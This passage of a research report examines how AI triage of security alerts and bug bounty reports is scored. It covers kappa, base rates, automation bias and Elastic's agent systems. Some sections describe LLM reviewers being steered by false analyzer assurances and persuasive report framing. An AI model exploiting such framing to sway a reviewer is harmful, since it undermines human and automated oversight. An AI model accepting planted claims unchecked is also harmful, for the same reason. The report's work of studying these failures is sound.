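### Public reports and ordinary ones

The reports in the Stevens study are also unusual because they are public. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a resolved report becomes public by default within 30 days of either side asking to publish it, unless the other side objects. A report closed for any other reason becomes public only if both sides agree. HackerOne's *Disclosure* confirms that verified programs start with this setting. The rule favors valid reports. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne co-founder Rice (2026) reports that the company received 46,947 submissions in March 2026 and that roughly 25% were valid, compared with 86% in the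 Stevens study.

If only the mix of reports changed, so that 25% were valid, and GPT-5 kept the same recall, it would agree with reviewers on only 43% of reports. Rejecting every report would agree with them on 75%. GPT-5's kappa would be about 0.11, and only 30% of the reports it accepted would be valid, down from 88% in the public sample.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Ordinary submissions probably include more obvious junk than the rejected reports that someone agreed to publish, and junk might be easier for GPT-5 to reject. HackerOne's other 75% may also include reports of real flaws that somebody else reported first, and a model cannot identify these duplicates from the text of one report.

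### How often security engineers agree

It is easier to tell whether a machine's agreement with reviewers is low if we know how often reviewers agree with each other. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few such figures for security alerts. The team, from Amazon Web Services, built 794 test cases for AI agents that investigate incidents. Of these, 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless.

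The team started from 129 patterns found in records of real incidents, with customer details removed. Software recreated each situation in a dedicated cloud environment and carried out the attack, which produced real logs. An LLM then varied details such as names, regions and techniques. Five security engineers with three to eight years of incident response experience labeled the cases. One engineer labeled each case, a second reviewed it, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The engineers agreed 94.2% of the time on whether a case was an attack, with a kappa of 0.87.

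Amazon's agent missed 14 of the attacks and raised false alarms on 85 of the harmless cases. It matched the final labels on 87.5% of the cases, for a kappa of about 0.73, which is reasonably close to the engineers' agreement of 0.87. This is a fairer comparison than 0.87 against GPT-5's 0.20 on bug reports, because the agent and the engineers worked on the same cases.

The engineers' figure is probably higher than working analysts would reach on live alerts. The team designed the harmless cases to look suspicious at first but to be "definitively benign upon investigation". Engineers also rejected about 15% of the variations because the events were unrealistic or left too little evidence. A live SOC cannot discard unclear alerts. In the South Florida study, many disagreements were over activity that the available evidence could not explain.

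The labeling process may also have raised agreement, since an engineer reviewing a colleague's label may be inclined to accept it. Begimher and colleagues report the same two figures, 94.2% and 0.87, for a separate exercise in which engineers scored the agent's written reports. It is unclear whether they measured agreement twice and got identical results.

Their estimate of ordinary performance is much lower. They say experienced analysts under time pressure typically catch 85 to 90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms. Two such analysts would agree on only 68 to 76% of the SIR-Bench cases if they made their mistakes independently. Real analysts would probably agree somewhat more often, because they tend to find the same cases difficult.

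Even if live analysts were as skilled and consistent as the engineers, their kappa would be much lower. Suppose two people each mislabel 3% of attacks and 3% of harmless alerts, independently of each other. They agree 94.2% of the time whatever the mix of alerts. In SIR-Bench, where 60% of cases are attacks, their kappa would be 0.88. If only 1% of alerts are attacks, it falls to 0.23, because about three quarters of the alerts each person flags are harmless, and the two rarely flag the same harmless alert. In a SOC with that mix, a machine with a kappa of 0.23 would be doing as well as a person, so a target of 0.87 taken from a benchmark would make no sense.

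### What a published figure should state

Interpreting an agreement rate first requires knowing the share of items in each class, because that share determines what a program would score by giving every item the same label. For example, Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports 85% agreement with human engineers on bug bounty submissions to the software company. That would be a good result on an evenly split sample, but slightly worse than accepting everything on the Stevens sample.

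Readers also need to know how the sample was chosen and how many items of the rarer class it contains. GPT-5's recall on invalid reports is based on 280 of them, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks, a random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain about ten attacks, and missing one would lower recall by ten points. How the reviewers worked also matters. The South Florida verdicts imply a kappa of about 0.50, but the analysts in that study picked the tickets themselves and read the machine's draft first (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*).

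The agreement figure should also show whether the errors are missed violations or false alarms. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two classifiers on 1,000 items, 83 of which break a rule. One catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the other catches 47 and raises 69. The second matches the correct labels more often, by 90% to 85%, and also has the higher kappa, 0.42 against 0.38. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because it has the higher balanced accuracy, the average of recall for the two classes. They want to compare how often different AI models break rules, and balanced accuracy suits that purpose. But none of these summary scores can settle whether catching 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms to a triage team. Publishing the counts of true and false positives and negatives lets each team decide.

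The direction of errors matters for severity ratings as well. Feng and colleagues point out that random errors do limited damage to a repair queue, while consistent overestimates change its order without anyone noticing. When they gave each model one worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports in their test as low.

A published figure should also include how often human reviewers agree with each other on the same items, without seeing one another's answers. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the machine falls short of human reviewers or the task has no settled answer. Feng and colleagues propose collecting several independent severity ratings for each report, each with its reasons, so that a model can be scored against every defensible answer instead of only the one a vendor and a researcher negotiated.

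## When the reviewer has already seen the machine's answer

A reviewer's judgment is independent if she reaches it without knowing the machine's verdict. This is rare in live triage, because the case usually includes the verdict when she opens it. She may agree because she checked the evidence or because she accepted the verdict without checking, and the record looks the same either way. Recorded agreement can therefore rise without the machine's verdicts becoming more accurate.

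As an illustration, suppose reviewers working alone would agree with the machine on 80% of items. They now see its verdict first, adopt it unexamined on a random half of the items, and judge the rest as before. They agree on all of one half and 80% of the other, so recorded agreement is 90%. In general, if a is the agreement rate of independent reviewers and c is the share of verdicts they adopt unexamined,

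recorded agreement = c + (1 − c) × a

Copying the machine's answer makes reviewers agree with it more often but does not necessarily make them more accurate. With only two possible verdicts, whenever the machine and a reviewer would have disagreed, exactly one of them is right. If the machine is right in half of those cases, copying it removes as many mistakes as it adds. If the reviewers are right more often than the machine, copying it makes the final verdicts worse. Cohen's kappa does not correct for this, because it subtracts only the agreement expected by chance and still counts the agreement that comes from copying.

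### The same labels, two different scores

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of seeing a machine's answer in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about the pandemic and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

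The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical both times. The score of a model from Meta likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

People who saw the suggestions also agreed with each other more. The five annotators unanimously backed 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided, and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. High agreement among human reviewers is therefore weak evidence of quality if they all saw the same suggestion.

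The task was subjective, so nobody can say whether the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. Its suggestions still changed the results. The unaided group found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions found it in 19. Security analysts can check more facts than these crowdworkers could, and might copy suggestions less.

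### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

Elastic sells security software and uses it in its own SOC. In *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (August 2026), Elastic reports that the accuracy of its AI triage rose from 60% to 92%. Elastic counts the AI's verdict as accurate when it matches the reason an analyst chose when closing the case, so these figures are agreement rates.

In the original version, the AI agents worked from the current alert and the logs they could search. They added a long summary to each case, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than triaging the case by hand.

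The team kept the same model and gave it more context. Software now looks up the investigation guide that engineers wrote for the detection rule behind the alert. It also checks personnel records to see whether the user joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a higher-risk department such as the help desk. It then collects the cases closed on the same rule in the past 30 days, along with the analysts' reasons for closing them.

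Three agents then work in sequence:

- The Pattern Finder compares the alert with the past cases, works out what share were false positives or harmless, and looks for earlier AI mistakes. It cannot run searches of its own.
- The L1 Investigation agent receives that analysis, follows the guide, searches for more evidence, and gives a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100%.
- The Summarizer turns the findings into a short comment for the case and for the team's Slack channel. It makes no investigative decisions.

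In each case, the agents record the AI's verdict and confidence, and the analyst must choose a closure reason. Another field holds her summary of why she closed the case. She can also tick a box marked "AI Incorrect?" and explain what was wrong, including when the verdict was right but the AI's summary was misleading. A dashboard compares the AI's verdict with the closure reason, so it counts a mismatch even if nobody ticks the box.

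These records also guide later verdicts. Under the Pattern Finder's instructions, the analyst's closure reason and summary "should be seen as the truth". If the AI called earlier alerts suspicious and analysts closed them as false positives, the agent checks the analysts' notes for the reason.

After making these changes, Elastic added a Slack button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Elastic says its analysts now clear most alerts with a single click.

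### Better verdicts or easier agreement?

The extra context plausibly improved the verdicts. If analysts closed 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts as false positives, that history is useful, and the old agents didn't have it. Zheng and colleagues' bug bounty test supports this, because giving GPT-5 similar past cases also raised its agreement with reviewers who had never seen its answers.

But Elastic's two percentages probably measure different things. At 60%, analysts were ignoring the summaries, so many of their verdicts were probably close to independent. At 92%, they were reading the AI's conclusion before recording their own. The formula above gives a rough idea of how much unexamined copying would produce 92%, depending on how good the new verdicts are:

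| Agreement if analysts judged independently | Share adopted unexamined to reach 92% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% |
| 92% | 0% |

Copying alone could explain the rise only if analysts accepted four out of five verdicts without examining them. A mixture of better verdicts and copying seems more likely, though the proportions can't be determined from the figures. The button may not have contributed much to the original rise, since Elastic added it after changing the context. It probably inflates later figures, because agreeing now takes one click, while disagreeing means choosing a reason and perhaps writing an explanation.

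The new agents may also have improved at predicting analysts' decisions without improving at recognizing attacks, since they can copy analysts' mistakes, as the Sophos classifier does. Cases closed with the button presumably enter the same 30-day history. If an analyst confirmed an AI mistake without checking it, that record could then lead the agents to repeat the mistake.

A blind test would separate these explanations. Elastic could take a random sample of new cases and hide the AI's verdict and summary until the analyst had recorded a closure reason. It could then run both the old and new agents on those cases. If the new agents matched the analysts about 92% of the time and the old ones about 60%, the context would account for the gain. If the new agents matched them only 75% of the time, the other 17 points would come from analysts seeing the AI's answer.

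Those 17 points would not all come from careless copying, since an analyst who would otherwise have been wrong can reach the right verdict after reading a good summary. Elastic would also need cases with known answers, such as simulated attacks, to find out whether seeing the AI's verdict helps.

The answer affects how much the company can safely automate. Musquez, the Elastic engineer who wrote the account, lists a later post in *Articles by Maggie Musquez* on how the SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. It breaks down the AI's accuracy by confidence level. If "accuracy" again means agreement with analysts who had seen the verdict, the company may be removing human review partly because analysts had accepted the AI's verdicts without checking them.

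### How much a wrong verdict sways people

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine, which has some of the best measurements. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

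| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

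People can also adopt wrong advice without doing any worse. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, they scored 24.6%, compared with 19.3% for people without help, a difference that could be chance. These questions were hard enough that most people would have failed them anyway. Wrong advice is riskier when the reviewer would have judged the case correctly on her own.

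There are few studies of security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little research on how different trust signals, such as displayed confidence, affect analysts' decisions to escalate. In one of the exceptions, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts. The study was designed to compare four styles of explanation, not to measure how far a wrong verdict misleads an analyst.

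The evidence on content moderators is also limited. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions and their judgments came to match the software's closely.

Professionals may be less susceptible than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A SOC analyst knows more than those workers and has more reason to care, but she also faces a long queue, and the radiologists showed the bias despite their expertise.

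### Ignoring correct advice

Reviewers can also ignore a machine's correct answers. Elastic's analysts stopped reading the summaries. This was reasonable because the tool disagreed with them 40% of the time, but it meant they also missed any correct and useful findings.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) observed both failures in one study. They asked 34 people to identify phishing emails and 24 to identify intrusions in network data, both alone and with an LLM assistant. None was a professional security analyst. The assistants were Llama 2 and GPT-4, both well behind current models.

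| What participants did | Phishing | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected their own mistake after correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Gave up a correct answer after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

Participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. However, only 9% of the assistant's responses were wrong in the phishing task and 13% in the intrusion task, so participants had far fewer chances to be misled. Overall, the advice helped. In the intrusion task, participants caught 59% of attacks alone and 75% with the assistant, although everyone worked alone first and may have improved with practice.

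In the phishing task, participants were more likely to follow advice when the assistant sounded certain. Elastic instructs its Summarizer to write a short conclusion with "no hedging", for an analyst who has five seconds. That makes the comment quick to read, but it may lead analysts to accept verdicts that deserve a closer look.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

One remedy is to make reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes experiments in which such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Explanations can even make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving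 the problem unaided. A link to the exact log entry behind a claim is therefore likely to help an analyst more than another paragraph of reasoning.

Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, where three such methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter versions produce better decisions but make the software less pleasant to use. According to *ContextBuddy* (2025), delaying a recommendation can also lead experienced analysts who distrust AI to ignore good advice. Its own system shows the evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one.

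A milder option is to slow down only the people most likely to accept advice too quickly. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers made users wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Showing low-trust users a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had no such benefit.

Making corrections easy matters too, though perhaps only slightly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were skeptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected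 more correct figures.

Participants in that experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Triage reviewers may likewise catch a wrong address in a summary more easily than a mistaken inference about what the activity means.

Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the machine's answer takes up much of the time that triage software saves. A SOC could require it only for a random sample of cases, which would limit the extra work and also provide the blind comparisons that Elastic's figures lack.

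### AI reviewers can defer too

An organization might try to avoid automation bias by using a second AI as the reviewer. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether LLMs defer to a static analyzer's output when they look for security flaws in code. A static analyzer inspects code without running it and reports, for example, whether the code checks the size of an input before using it.

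The study used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed. The models received the code with either true notes from the analyzer or false notes that the researchers had written. A false assurance said that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm said that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted most of these claims by reading the code. The study covers 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four companies.

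The false assurances did more harm than the false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%. An alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found, while an assurance gave it a reason not to look. In its answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

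Liu and Gao then fixed their prediction and tested it on seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of them found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. This effect was not universal, partly because some models call nearly every function vulnerable regardless of the notes. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 configurations.

The models seem to have been able to check the assurances but often did not. When asked to verify each claim separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Telling it during the audit to treat assurances as unverified looked very effective at first, but the gain shrank on new code and could have been chance. Having the model audit the code before seeing the notes, much as a human reviewer might decide before seeing the machine's answer, also did little against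 false assurances.

A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code and passed the claims that the code contradicted to a second call, which did the audit. On 300 new pairs, this raised the share of flaws deepseek-chat detected when the notes gave false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance. Just asking a model to reconsider can make its verdicts worse. In a small preliminary test, five of the seven verdicts that changed became false alarms about functions that had been fixed.

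The study covers isolated functions and deliberately false notes, so the numbers may not apply to security alerts. But a note that an alert looks harmless resembles an assurance, and may likewise give a reviewing model a reason to stop looking. Elastic's investigating agent receives the Pattern Finder's analysis, including the share of similar past cases that were harmless, before it searches for evidence. The agent is instructed to check whether the current alert contradicts that pattern. Even so, agreement between the two agents is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

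## Who is right when a test can settle the matter

A second opinion, from a person or another model, may repeat the first one's mistake. Deciding who was right requires a reference answer that depends on neither opinion. Security teams can get one by reproducing a reported flaw, staging an attack so that they know what caused the alerts, or waiting for later evidence.

### Reproducing, staging and waiting

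Reproducing the attack is the most direct test. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes software that builds working attacks on web applications, notes that a successful attack shows both that an attacker can reach the flawed code and that the attack works under the application's real conditions.

A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw proves much less than a successful one. The written steps may be incomplete, as they are in many published advisories, according to *Ulysses*, or the flaw may need a setting that the test machine lacks. Teams faced this problem in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, in a task where their systems had to label bug reports correct or incorrect. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes three teams whose systems mainly looked for a working attack that matched the report and gave no answer if they found none. Three other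 teams let a language model judge either way.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of one team's system, explains that waiting for proof could reduce a right answer's score by up to half, while a wrong answer scored nothing and lowered the team's accuracy. The team accepted a report only if it had a working attack or a matching repair.

A bug bounty program eventually has to answer each report, and it can require proof for rejections too. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes such a rule at the software company Splunk. The AI may call a report a duplicate only if an earlier report has the same root cause and affects the same operation. It may say that a behavior is intended only if the documentation, source code, configuration or running product confirms it. Without that evidence, the case stays incomplete.

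When researchers stage an attack, they can tell which alerts came from it. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded attacks and routine activity through monitoring software, matched each alert to the event behind it, and hid those matches from the agents they tested. With this method, researchers can count missed attacks, including any that an analyst would also have missed.

Harmless cases are harder to stage because a benign trigger often looks harmless only to someone who knows the organization, and a test environment contains only the context its designers put there. Begimher and colleagues built the clear-cut harmless cases in SIR-Bench from activity such as administrative work and access by business partners.

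Later evidence can overturn a verdict in live work, but only if someone looks for it. SecurityBrief UK reports that the security company Intezer scanned computers after alerts and, in 1.6% of the alerts it followed up this way, found an active break-in although the security software had recorded the threat as dealt with. Finding a break-in proves that a dismissal was wrong, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that it was right, since the attacker may have left or hidden well.

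### Elastic's bug bounty system

Elastic received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical one. The company built a system on Anthropic's Claude that does the first pass for about $2 a report. HackerOne's AI filters the submissions beforehand, so the ones it screens out never reach Elastic's system.

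The analysis has eight stages:

1. Summarize what the researcher claims.
2. Judge whether it is a security problem or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Judge whether a realistic attacker could exploit it.
4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. Score the severity with CVSS.
6. Decide whether the system can reproduce the flaw, and with which products installed.
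7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking the researcher for more information.
8. Recheck the analysis for borrowed wording, undue weight on the claimed severity, and conflicts with decisions on similar past reports.

Elastic considers the exploitability stage the most important. Claude has to work out who the attacker would be, whether they already have equivalent access, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. A flaw that only an administrator can exploit matters little if the administrator's normal permissions already allow the same damage.

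Product rules guide these judgments because many reports describe intended features. For example, Elastic's software is designed to send web requests to other servers, so doing this counts as a flaw only if it bypasses a security control or if ordinary users can make the software do it. A single request that crashes the server is a bug, but flooding the server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports Elastic receives describe flooding.

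The system also uses Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report. The rate is below 10% for some types and above 50% for others, and the system requires more evidence for the rarely accepted ones. Elastic credits the rules and these rates with the largest gain in accuracy. Both could preserve reviewers' old mistakes, as could the past cases that guide Elastic's SOC agents.

A separate Claude process, the adversarial review, then challenges the analysis. It scores the severity from the original report before seeing the first score, then checks the choice of attacker, the use of the product rules, any wording copied from the researcher, and the acceptance rate for that type of flaw. It can agree, adjust specific ratings, or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and gives an engineer both assessments. In Elastic's tests, the review found problems in roughly 15% of cases.

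If the analysis recommends reproduction, a temporary machine installs the product and runs the researcher's steps in isolation. A person makes the final decision on every report.

### What the 85% measures

The system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports with known outcomes. An outcome was "known" if Elastic's staff had accepted or rejected the report, so the reference answer is still the reviewer's verdict. Unlike with the 92% figure from Elastic's SOC, the AI's answer could not have influenced the reviewers, because they had already decided.

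Elastic also tuned the system on its own history of 3,317 reports. The engineers began with a sample of 300, examined every error, added rules and ran the system again. After five rounds, accuracy on the sample rose from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Part of that gain may come from rules that fit those 300 reports better than they would fit others.

The full history revealed errors that had not appeared in the sample. The system accepted too many reports of injection, where an attacker slips commands into input. It rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Access control, which governs what each user may see and do, remained the hardest category. The engineers responded by adding more rules, along with examples from the same history. The 764 reports apparently come from that history too, so the 85% is not the result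 of a clean test on unseen reports. In August 2026, Elastic was still collecting results from live use.

A precision of 68% means that staff had rejected about a third of the reports the system would have accepted. The number it wrongly rejected depends on how many it accepted. If it accepted 30% of the sample, roughly the share that passes analysis in live use, then wrong acceptances made up 9.6% of all reports and wrong rejections 6.4%. Staff would have accepted about 27%, so a system that rejected every report would have matched their decisions 73% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.61, well above GPT-5's 0.20 in the Stevens study, where the model had no product rules. But the system would have rejected about a quarter of the reports that staff accepted.

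Reproducing the findings could show which of these disagreements came from machine errors, but Elastic does this for only some reports. It confirmed about half of the findings it tried to reproduce. Some of the others failed to reproduce, often because the researcher had used a version without the latest fixes. In the rest, the reported behavior was normal for the researcher's configuration. Elastic calls reproduction "expensive but decisive", but these last cases are decided by a judgment about how the product should behave.

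Elastic's system tries to reproduce only the reports that pass its analysis, and it rejects about 70% without a test. Elastic says in one place that it reproduces about 40% of the reports that pass, and in another that it reproduces about 30% of all reports. Out of every 100 reports, that would mean between 6 and 15 confirmed flaws and 70 untested rejections. Reproduction can therefore reveal the system's false positives but not its false negatives. Elastic could measure the false negatives by trying to reproduce a random sample of rejected reports. At its stated cost of $0.80 to $4.90 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost less than $500.

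### Do the disagreements reach an expert?

Elastic's system agrees with people on 85% of reports, from which Elastic infers that the remaining 15% "go straight to the people best equipped to assess them". This does not follow, because Elastic found the disagreements by comparing the AI's recommendations with decisions that people had already made. A new report has no human decision yet, so the system can flag it as doubtful but cannot identify it as one of the 15%.

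The adversarial review's figure of roughly 15% instead counts cases where the review caught a problem in the analysis, including severity scores that it may have simply corrected. Suppose that, out of 100 reports, the system gets 15 wrong and flags 15. It would flag about two of the 15 mistakes if its flags were unrelated to its errors, and all of them if the flags worked perfectly. Elastic's published figures are compatible with either case.

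Elastic could check this with its existing data by counting how many of the about 115 disagreements in the 764 reports the review had flagged. Its SOC team has done something similar for alerts, where Musquez breaks down the AI's accuracy by its stated confidence.

An engineer decides every case, so even an unflagged mistake reaches a person. Elastic therefore concludes that accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". That is true only if the engineer would notice the mistake, and she may miss it because she starts from a finished analysis designed to let her decide in minutes.

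### Framing bias

Elastic uses the term "framing bias" for the tendency to judge a finding in the report's own terms instead of assessing it independently. If a researcher calls a flaw critical, the reviewer starts looking for reasons it might be. Elastic calls this the largest source of wrong triage by both people and AI. It does not publish a count of errors by cause, so the ranking is its engineers' judgment. They did find that early versions of the system adopted a report's language without checking it in over 30% of analyses.

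Psychologists call this bias anchoring. In a classic experiment, people who saw the random number 65 guessed that African countries made up 45% of the United Nations, while people who saw 10 guessed 25%. A claimed severity score can work in the same way, and the prose around it adds to the effect. Feng and colleagues note that bug bounty reports use phrases like "could lead to remote code execution" to convey urgency.

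In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight LLMs judged the same code differently when the text around it changed. One test varied the task, from verifying that the code met security standards to identifying threats. Another added an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable", and a third attributed the code to a senior security engineer or a junior developer. They measured how much recall and the false alarm rate changed between the reassuring and alarming versions. The average effect was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the attributed author.

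The alarming versions led the models to flag more code, both vulnerable and safe, so recall and false alarms rose by nearly the same amount. The models did not get better at finding flaws, and they often changed a verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw. This is a problem for scoring triage, because a model can reach the correct verdict for a reason unrelated to the code.

Not every study finds an effect. Liu and Gao cite a benchmark of 100 samples in which misleading code comments did not significantly change frontier models' verdicts. Such comments may influence models less than a whole report written to persuade.

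According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), human reviewers can also no longer treat clear, orderly writing as a sign of careful work, because anyone can now generate a report that looks professional. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reporter's reputation also influences reviewers.

Elastic's adversarial review is only a partial remedy. It starts without the first analysis but uses the same report, so the researcher's framing can mislead both processes in the same way. In another experiment that Liu and Gao cite, hiding unverifiable comments from a model protected its verdicts better than telling it to distrust them. This suggests that Elastic could better protect the review by withholding the claimed severity and impact until it has scored the flaw, leaving only the steps and the evidence. The review would have to score the flaw without some useful explanation.

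### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

Simulated investigations can also show whether a machine helps people reach a known answer. The best-known example is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security standards and training, ran the study in July and August 2025. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to work with or without Dropzone AI, a commercial tool that investigates alerts. Those without it used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft.

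Every participant investigated the same two alerts, one about unauthorized access to files in Amazon's cloud and the other about a series of failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords. Graders compared the answers with ideal responses written by experts. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the underlying accuracy figures, which differ from the advertised gains.

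| | Cloud storage alert | Failed logins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI tool | 97% | 85% |
| Accuracy without it | 86% | 81% |
| Advertised gain in accuracy | 22% | 29% |
| Advertised gain in speed | 45% | 61% |

The accuracy figures differ by 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms. Neither pair matches the 22% and 29% in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025), which may measure something different. Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype*, a download page for the report, describes the 22% and 29% as gains in accuracy "in identifying required actions". But a Dropzone AI post describes the same numbers as the likelihood of reaching the correct conclusion, which does not fit the table.

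If the accuracy figures are shares of analysts who answered correctly, and the groups were about equal in size, the four-point difference could easily be chance, but the 11-point difference probably is not. Two alerts are also a very small sample. A tool that happened to suit both would look good even if it did badly on others, and adding participants would not fix that.

The study compares people with and without AI help, so it cannot show whether the tool would have done better alone. It also cannot rule out over-reliance, which can only be tested with cases where the AI is wrong. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' nearly equal confidence as a sign that the AI users were not depending on it too much, but an analyst who copies a correct answer can be as confident as one who worked it out.

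Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says that its own researchers analyzed the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. Dropzone advertises that 94% of "skeptical" analysts became advocates of AI, although participants had rated their attitude to AI at 8.6 out of 10 before they started.

An earlier Microsoft trial with 149 novices found that the company's own assistant improved accuracy by 7%. Ndichu and colleagues discount this result because the vendor ran the evaluation without blinding.

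### Analysts and a machine judge the same emails

Microsoft later scored people and a machine on the same cases. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders and security researchers examined them in depth and judged 11 to be malicious. Microsoft's agent classified all 93 correctly. Outside analysts without the agent caught 79% of the malicious emails they saw, and only 42% of the emails they flagged were malicious.

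The agent's perfect score is based on only 11 malicious emails. Microsoft puts the agent's precision and recall at about 80% on much larger samples. At that level, it would miss about as many malicious emails as the analysts did but raise far fewer false alarms. The pay scheme explains some of the analysts' false alarms. They earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, so flagging an email earned more points on average whenever the chance that it was malicious exceeded one in five.

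People can be too trusting as well as too cautious. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each judged 146 invented emails. They missed 25.3% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones, whereas Microsoft's unaided analysts wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails they reviewed.

Because the agent made no mistakes, Bono planted some by changing its verdict on certain emails and adding plausible explanations. Bono could then measure automation bias among security analysts, which most other studies have not done.

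| Agent's verdict | Analysts' errors when they saw it | Analysts' errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% |

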